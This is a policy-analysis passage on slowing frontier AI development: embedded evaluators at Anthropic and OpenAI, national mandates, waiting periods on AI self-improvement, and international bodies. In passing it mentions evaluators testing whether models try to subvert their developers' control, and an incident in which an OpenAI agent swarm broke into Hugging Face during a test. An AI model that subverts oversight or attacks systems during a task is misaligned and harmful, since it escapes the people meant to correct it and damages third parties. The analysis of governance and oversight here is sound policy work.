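Each of these clauses is defensible on its own, since restraint by one company may protect nobody. But together they mean that one company's lapse can loosen the rules at several others. And if every company waits for another to slow down first, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. An agreement with a common starting date would solve this second problem, as long as the companies could see whether the others had started.

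### What the evaluators may see and publish

Competitors cannot inspect each other's training runs without learning trade secrets, so Amodei would give the job to embedded evaluators. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and they would report any incidents they found.

METR had tried a lighter form of this earlier in the year, with four developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what the public version could disclose. METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at regular intervals, without waiting for new releases. Regular checks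 would suit a slowdown, because a race can speed up for months before the public sees a new model.

Anthropic began embedding a METR team in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's published conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

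OpenAI followed on 16 November, introducing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by assessor. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rest in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
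|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the models and from AI-driven research | Employee-like, for six people | Own conclusions; Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI must attest to what employees say, unless Apollo can prove it independently |
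| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, but METR sets the priorities | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and any further access | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

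Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its pilot does not amount to that, and Mowshowitz, who praises OpenAI's choice of assessors, says the same of the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

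The gap between September's promise and November's terms does harm beyond OpenAI. In the two-company example, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks the other is to keep its word. If a rival was 70% confident in September, a small disappointment would be enough to bring its confidence below two thirds.

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they still limited what METR could publish in its first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which is the question that matters most for pace. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

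Under any agreement, the evidence most likely to convince a rival would often be the evidence that a company least wants the rival to have, so members would have to accept an evaluator's verdict without seeing the reasons for it. Members may tolerate that for a waiting period, but it is much harder to accept for a limit on how much research AI does, because the evidence is ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

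Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to check. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that outsiders can argue about it. An agreement that started with a waiting period or a compute limit would avoid part of her objection while the methods improved.

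### Independence and legal force

Critics doubt that the evaluators can be independent of the companies that give them access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

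Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that pay could undermine evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who sit in the same office and have the same skills, but earn a fifth of that, will eventually apply for a job there, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on the company's funders. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

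The companies have answered some of this. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing that finding suggests that METR was not simply trying to please Anthropic. Still, the disagreement did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and a report that threatened a training run worth billions of dollars would be a harder test of METR's independence.

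Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may still make the models safer, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have little reason to rely on it.

Karpf mainly objects to the comparison with banks. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent, but the government requires banks to accept them. American regulators can demand a bank's records, fine it, or order it to stop what it is doing. Karpf is right that METR can do none of these things to Anthropic. An evaluator that finds a breach can only report it and hope that somebody acts. Even legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the regulator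 had not forced it to fix them in time.

How much the lack of enforcement power matters depends on the companies' incentives. If each company would keep its word once it trusted the others to keep theirs, an evaluator mainly has to supply accurate information. A company that expelled its evaluators would alert its rivals. But if a company would gain by cheating even when it trusted its rivals to comply, an evaluator's report alone will not stop it.

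The contracts can at least ensure that the warning becomes public. Apollo Research and Transluce both insisted on the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited their work, and Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Developers could write access and resources into an agreement, but the weight given to findings depends on executives, who would have to slow a training run because an outsider told them to.

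## The case for a national law

Without a mandate, an executive who continues a training run against an evaluator's advice breaks a promise at worst. A mandate, which is a legal duty that a government sets and backs with penalties, would make this illegal. It would also apply to Meta, which has refused to take part in a coordinated slowdown, and to any developer that joined an agreement and later regretted it.

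### What a law adds to a promise

Dario Amodei long hoped that setting a good example would do much to spread responsible practices. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which these practices spread because they attract talent. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates will name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Even if every recruit is sincere, example works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that slows down gives up part of its lead, and a rival that wants the lead has little reason to slow down too. A large enough penalty gives the rival a reason, as the two-company example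 showed.

Legislators also have a better claim than company executives to decide on behalf of the public. The executives who now set the pace of AI answer to boards and shareholders, and most of the people who could be harmed by a model that escapes human control own no shares. Legislators have to defend their decisions to those people at elections. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change which uses of the technology are profitable.

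Investors also give executives a reason to want a law. A chief executive who delays a model alone has to explain to shareholders why a rival should get ahead. If every developer must wait, the delay becomes a normal part of doing business. This argument became stronger in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

The first evidence since then points the other way. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first big stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading proves little. The delay may also have helped to calm AI safety advocates, whose criticism of the company was growing, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.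 Investors who accept a six-week delay might still object to a six-month one. But the rise makes it harder for executives to argue that shareholders prevent them from slowing down at all.

Amodei himself has given some of the best reasons to hesitate about a law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He also cites an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic tradeoffs well. And he mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons Anthropic asked for little more than transparency until 2026.

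A national law would not bind Chinese developers either, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow them indirectly. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and they could also steal American algorithms and models. If these improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

### The June proposal and the gap in it

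The laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois dealt mainly with disclosure. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents, and legislators could use this information to write stricter rules later. By June, Amodei thought it was time for those stricter rules. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that it had shown that AI was now a tool of "global and national strategic consequence".

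Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airplanes in the United States. Any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the results showed an unacceptable risk. To guard against political favoritism, he limited this power to the four dangers.

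The June plan did not cover training. Amodei wrote that harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI became more like nuclear material than airplanes, but that policy should not get ahead of the dangers. The Hugging Face break-in showed the plan's weakness, because a regulator that controlled only releases could not have blocked OpenAI's internal prototype.

### Amodei's five principles

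The November framework closes that gap and adds a limit on speed. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Amodei would first require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that a model used only inside the company is no safer from theft or malfunction than one the public can use. But an assessment made before training is partly a forecast, because the company cannot test the model yet.

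Under the principle of testing and auditing, government agencies or third parties they license would test every frontier model. The government could then block a model's release, internal use or even training if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic has its own reasons to want such a process after the export controls on two of its models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still trust a government more than companies judging their own products.

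A national law would require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators. A company could no longer expel them, which would address one of the complaints about Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR. The evaluators would also judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which the White House accord does not require auditors to do.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei notes that developers have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that model the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this would be dangerous for any company to attempt, and he wants a limit somewhere between the two. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly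 more capable model to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security research, but its rivals have no such restriction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, a day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

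The rule's effect depends on how it defines "significantly". If the wait applied to any model at least 10% better than the one before it on some agreed index, a company could produce three versions, each 5% better than the last, and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), posted by annawang, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The second 5% step would then bring the total gain to just over 10% and trigger the rule.

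The same proposal would make the waiting period easier to check. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and could not use that version internally until the wait ended, except for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could release one named version early in an emergency, such as when another model was already causing damage. The company could keep training the model during the wait, so the rule would slow the use of AI in research more than the growth of the model itself.

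Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modeled a 60- to 90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. The median delay was about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research, and between three and a half and five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, delayed the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining added only two or three days of delay, because Anthropic's other research continued.

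These forecasts are uncertain, and Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to secure the model and align it better. Those improvements may matter more than the days gained. But even the longer waiting period is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. An agency would have to extend the waiting period, or another rule would have to add the remaining time.

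Amodei proposes his fifth principle, pacing the frontier, as that other rule. In September he considered either limiting the computation companies use to improve capabilities or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks thresholds combined with the power to block training amount to "something close to a license to train". He also points out that a cap on computation would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas thresholds would not.

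Lifland would rather cap the computation used for AI research. He has the better argument on enforcement, at least for now, because checking chips is easier than checking whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Amodei's thresholds give companies a better incentive to solve safety problems, because a developer held at a threshold can resume as soon as it solves the problem, whereas solving it under a cap would not let the developer move any faster.

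### What OpenAI asked for in September

In his September statement for OpenAI, Chris Lehane also asked for a national law, which Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes as a reversal. Huamani reports that Lehane's ideal federal framework includes common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, greater national preparedness, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that a model would have to be evaluated before deployment and that the rules would depend on what the model can do.

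Lehane raised "when and how development should slow or stop", even at the expense of more capable models, in discussing international approaches. The national framework would measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, while Amodei's November plan would limit it. Starting with measurement, as Lehane does, makes some sense because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. But Congress could pass everything on his list without slowing any developer's training.

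| | Amodei, June | OpenAI, September | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Government, after a third party's tests | Congress sets common rules; independent assessors apply tests | A qualified agency, with government or licensed testers |
| **Trigger** | Computation above a threshold, then unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A model's capabilities, before deployment | The start of training or internal use; a large gain in capability; safeguards that lag behind |
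| **Limit on self-improvement** | Tests for automated research | Shared measures of progress | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| **Penalty** | Government blocks or reverses the release | Deployment waits for evaluation | Government blocks release, internal use or training |

All these plans penalize violations mainly through delay. For a developer in a close race, an order to stop training can hurt far more than a fine. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat as an ordinary business expense. But an order to stop deters a company only if it expects inspectors to notice a violation. A developer that secretly ignored a waiting period could gain weeks of faster research before anyone ordered it to stop, so a law would also need a separate penalty larger than the likely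 gain.

OpenAI's later statements have not moved much closer to supporting a legal limit on the pace of AI development. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (2026), Altman said in mid-September that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as combining collective action among developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. The company promised concrete proposals soon.

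On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and said developers should raise those limits only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that their essay gives the government no role and includes no waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI has accepted a mandate for testing and reporting but has mostly discussed slowing down as something developers would do together.

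### Congress, an agency and the states

Only Congress can give a federal agency the power to stop a training run anywhere in the country. But Congress is poorly suited to running the system afterwards, because a waiting period that is long enough for the models of 2027 may be far too short a year later, and passing a new law could take more than a year. Amodei therefore wants an agency that can lengthen the waiting period itself. An agency can hire people who understand the models and change its rules as the models improve. However, the president usually appoints its head, and the companies it regulates can offer its best staff much higher pay.

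In June Amodei also offered regulatory markets as an alternative, in which the government authorizes and inspects private organizations that do the testing. Private testers could probably hire faster than a government department. But developers might choose the most lenient tester, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose the agency that gave them the credit rating they wanted. The government could reduce that risk by assigning a tester to each developer.

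States have passed AI laws, such as California's SB 53, while Congress has debated. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so its legislature could affect most of the leading American AI developers. But a state has little access to what intelligence agencies know about foreign threats, and companies can move work elsewhere or challenge a state law in court.

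The main question between Washington and the states is whether a federal law should set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that stops them from going further. A ceiling works through preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The choice matters for a slowdown because, if Congress required testing but set no waiting period, a floor would let California add one, while a ceiling could forbid it.

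A company can have ordinary reasons to want a federal law that bars stricter state laws. It would deal with one regulator and one set of deadlines, and it could plan investments without worrying that the strictest state would effectively set the rules for the whole country. Developers that build a single model for the national market cannot easily train a slower version for California. A company that opposes any slowdown has another reason, since a weak federal law of this kind would protect it from stronger state laws.

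A federal floor, which states can exceed, suits a company that already does what a strict state might require. Anthropic gives evaluators access and has begun its own waiting period, so a state law requiring these practices would burden it less than some of its rivals. Critics see this advantage as regulatory capture. A floor also helps anyone who wants strong rules, for whatever reason, because states can still pass them if Congress doesn't.

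Amodei says a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he fought an attempt to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. He also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits because they complied with the regulations. Under his plan, a company that failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the harm it caused. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, although he would accept more federal preemption in areas such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety.

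OpenAI's position is less clear. Lehane supports state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem", so the company could still oppose any state law that it thinks doesn't. In October it asked for "harmonized frameworks", which could equally come from states copying one another or from Congress overriding them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI works with the states while its president funds a political group that wants preemption.

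### The Sanders-Casar bill

The strictest proposed mandate goes far beyond anything the companies have requested. In late September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor and control the technology. It would also direct the administration to seek international agreements on safety. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

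Shareholders pay a company's fine, but the threat of 20 years in prison gives the executives who make the decisions a strong personal reason to obey. A pause also spares regulators from judging whether each new model is safe enough, which appeals to anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to tell. Lifland, too, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would let research resume as slowly as possible.

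The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, opposes the bill in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). It believes the bill would damage innovation, economic growth, national security and free speech. It cites a projection that AI infrastructure will attract $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, and a Federal Reserve staff report that found this spending was already adding meaningfully to growth. It also objects that the pause has no fixed end. That is a serious flaw because an indefinite pause, unlike a waiting period, ends only when officials decide it is over, and they might never want to take the blame for ending it.

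R Street also accuses Sanders of contradicting himself. He has proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the leading AI companies and that a sovereign wealth fund share out the returns, yet the bill would shrink those returns. The two policies conflict less than R Street suggests, since a government could tax or own existing AI while forbidding more dangerous AI. But a government that owned half of each developer would lose money every month that its own pause continued, so it would be tempted to race, like the companies it was supposed to restrain.

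### Where legislation stands in December 2026

No federal statute limits the pace of AI development. OpenAI had asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on the subject.

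Any bill will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Trump has preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2025 he signed an order intended to curb state AI laws. The elections also gave a less direct mandate for a slowdown than Democrats may claim. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but voters who object to data centers may be thinking about electricity bills and have no view on how long a company should wait before using its newest model for research. States can keep legislating without Trump's signature, and one of them could set the first binding limit on the pace of AI development.

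## The case for an international agreement or body

A limit set by California or Congress binds only the developers that American law can reach. If only they slow down, developers abroad will keep going and one will eventually take the lead. People who want an international agreement conclude that a slowdown can last only under a rule that covers every country with a frontier developer. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wrote that companies and countries both face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

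### How much time one country can buy

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both improve at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and the Chinese developers catch up after a year. By then the frontier is six months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the Americans slow to three quarters of their speed, the lead lasts two years, and if they stop completely, it lasts six months, but the delay is six months in both cases. However a country spreads out its slowdown, the total delay equals its lead, and after that the other country's speed determines how fast the frontier advances.

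The real delay could be longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, as Lifland and his colleagues argued. If halving the American speed also cut the Chinese speed by a quarter, China would take two years to catch up, and the frontier would then be a year behind where it would otherwise have been. One country acting alone can therefore achieve more than opponents of a slowdown usually admit, but it would eventually lose its lead.

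Amodei proposes slowing down by no more than the lead, and he hopes this will provide an extra year or two. If the lead is only months, the slowdown would probably be shorter than that. To get the full year or two, he would need either an agreement with China or a bigger lead, and he has asked for both.

### Amodei's third step

The third step of the plan Amodei published in September was coordination with authoritarian governments. When he restated it in November, he named China and added the condition that the United States should pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". These American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

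He had explained the connection at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. If the United States stopped selling the chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Demis Hassabis rather than between two countries, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. In the example above, controls that extended the American lead from six months to nine would allow a slowdown that gained nine months. The controls would achieve part of what a treaty would, without requiring the Chinese government's agreement.

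Controls could also make a treaty easier to check. Inspectors can more easily measure how much computation a country uses for AI if it has few advanced chips and keeps them in known data centers. However, a country that cannot buy chips abroad has more reason to make its own, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count.

China wants the export controls relaxed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that AI chips and export controls still divided the two governments when their leaders met on 19 November. If the United States insisted on keeping the controls, it would rule out what is probably its most valuable concession before bargaining began. Keeping them makes sense for someone who expects the talks to fail and wants insurance. If Amodei thinks an agreement is achievable, he has yet to explain what the United States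 would offer in exchange for it.

### Standards, inspectors and limits

Calls for an "international body" can refer to technical standards, an inspection agency or a treaty limit, which differ greatly in how much control they give over the pace of AI development.

Committees of specialists write technical standards, which are shared definitions and methods, such as a common way to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, or a scale for the severity of incidents. OpenAI takes part in the AI committee of the two main international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. A standard doesn't slow development until a government or a contract makes it compulsory. But any limit that depends on a model's capabilities needs an agreed way of measuring them, and developers are a long way from having one. *AI Safety Regulation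 Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites a report by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the year to June 2026.

An inspection agency checks whether countries keep rules they have already accepted. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations or research to weapons. The ban on building weapons comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If inspectors find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. An "IAEA for AI" could reveal that a country was training models faster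 than it had promised, but the country would first have to agree to a limit.

A treaty limit is that promise, and it is the only one of the three that sets how fast AI development may go. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The cap worked as a legal rule because inspectors can count warheads. Since they have no similar way to count AI capability, governments would probably have to limit chips or computation instead, and lower the limit regularly to keep it effective. They could hardly negotiate a new treaty every year, so they would have to let a joint body change the number, and few governments like to hand over that sort of power.

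### OpenAI's retreat from the IAEA model

OpenAI used to want all three. Early in 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models. That May, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, and would have the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. More than three years before Amodei proposed a speed limit, they also suggested that the leading projects could agree, with the backing of such an organization, to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

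OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep the agency's work narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning not to "water down the focus" by applying similar standards to much weaker technology.

The comparison with the IAEA was still being made in May 2026, but by then OpenAI had a milder body in mind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane saw a chance for the United States to use its lead to build a global system that might include China. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that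 "participate and follow the rules".

Access to American models is a real incentive for countries without a frontier developer. It is a weak incentive for China, which trains its own models and whose participation matters most for a slowdown.

The Hugging Face break-in renewed discussion of how fast AI should be developed. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt to new capabilities, Axios reported. In early September, Lehane included the pace of development in the company's case for global standards.

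The company published its detailed international plan on 21 September, two days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the section headings promise a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, and American leadership. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three areas that the standards could cover:

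1. **Self-improvement.** How to measure progress toward it, and how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company.
2. **Human oversight.** Which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
3. **Incidents.** How to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity.

In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, Curi (2026) adds that the incident standards would cover tests as well as models in public use. This matters because the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

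But under OpenAI's proposal, the standards would be binding only if a government wrote them into law. In OpenAI's words, quoted by Constantin, they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". OpenAI compares this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their authority. In 2023 the company's leaders had imagined an authority that could restrict deployment, whereas the body they proposed in September 2026 could tell a government how fast self-improvement was going but could not require it to act.

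The smaller plan is defensible because the Trump administration would be very unlikely to give foreign inspectors power over American companies, whereas specialists can start work on measurements without a treaty. The safety institutes that OpenAI wants to build on already exist in ten countries, including Britain, France, Japan, India and Kenya, and they would work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. China is not one of the ten. Gizmodo, in the title of an article summarized in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), asks whether China would be "okay with that". A Chinese developer might adopt a good measuring method wherever it came from, but a group without China can't decide how fast China develops AI.

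The plan is also slightly at odds with OpenAI's own work. Its first listed goal is to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, so the plan's standards would have to identify the point at which the company's own main research project had gone too far.

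### Hassabis and a shared laboratory

Demis Hassabis has described more ambitious international institutions than either of his rivals, though mostly in interviews and without much detail. He told the Guardian in October 2023 that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for them. He wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to follow and study AI safety, and "one day" perhaps an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems.

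By early 2025 he had expanded his proposal for a CERN. He now wanted an international collaboration at the frontier of artificial general intelligence, an agency to monitor unsafe projects, and a sort of technical United Nations through which many countries could influence how people use such systems. A joint laboratory would deal with speed differently from a treaty, because if the best researchers all worked on one project, they would have nobody to race against and could take as long as they needed. It would also put the most powerful AI under one management, which is what Zuckerberg fears most, and Google would have to contribute research that is worth a great deal to its shareholders.

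When asked in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would favor a pause if every other company and country also paused. His answer sounds sincere, but the question was very easy because its condition removes everything that makes a pause difficult. His proposal for an industry-funded American standards body is more practical, but the body would have no power over foreign developers. Mills reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body and expect to launch it by early 2027. International coordination has support elsewhere in Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck lists Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, among those who signed the employees' letter.

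### What governments have offered

The employees addressed their letter to Washington because no company can negotiate with China. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted help building the tools for a slowdown, not a stop or a pause. Such tools might include a way to check how much computation a data center uses for training without revealing what it trains. Governments need such a check before they can sign a limit that either side would trust, and engineers can work on it while diplomats negotiate.

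Washington has since agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Curi reports that shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed how each country might notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The two governments reached their agreement within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and neither government offered to slow down.

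The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, though it removed no missiles. AI agents create a similar danger. If a swarm like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect the American government. An early call could prevent a crisis, but only if someone in Washington knew what had happened. OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own tests, so the channel will work only as well as each country's rules on monitoring and reporting.

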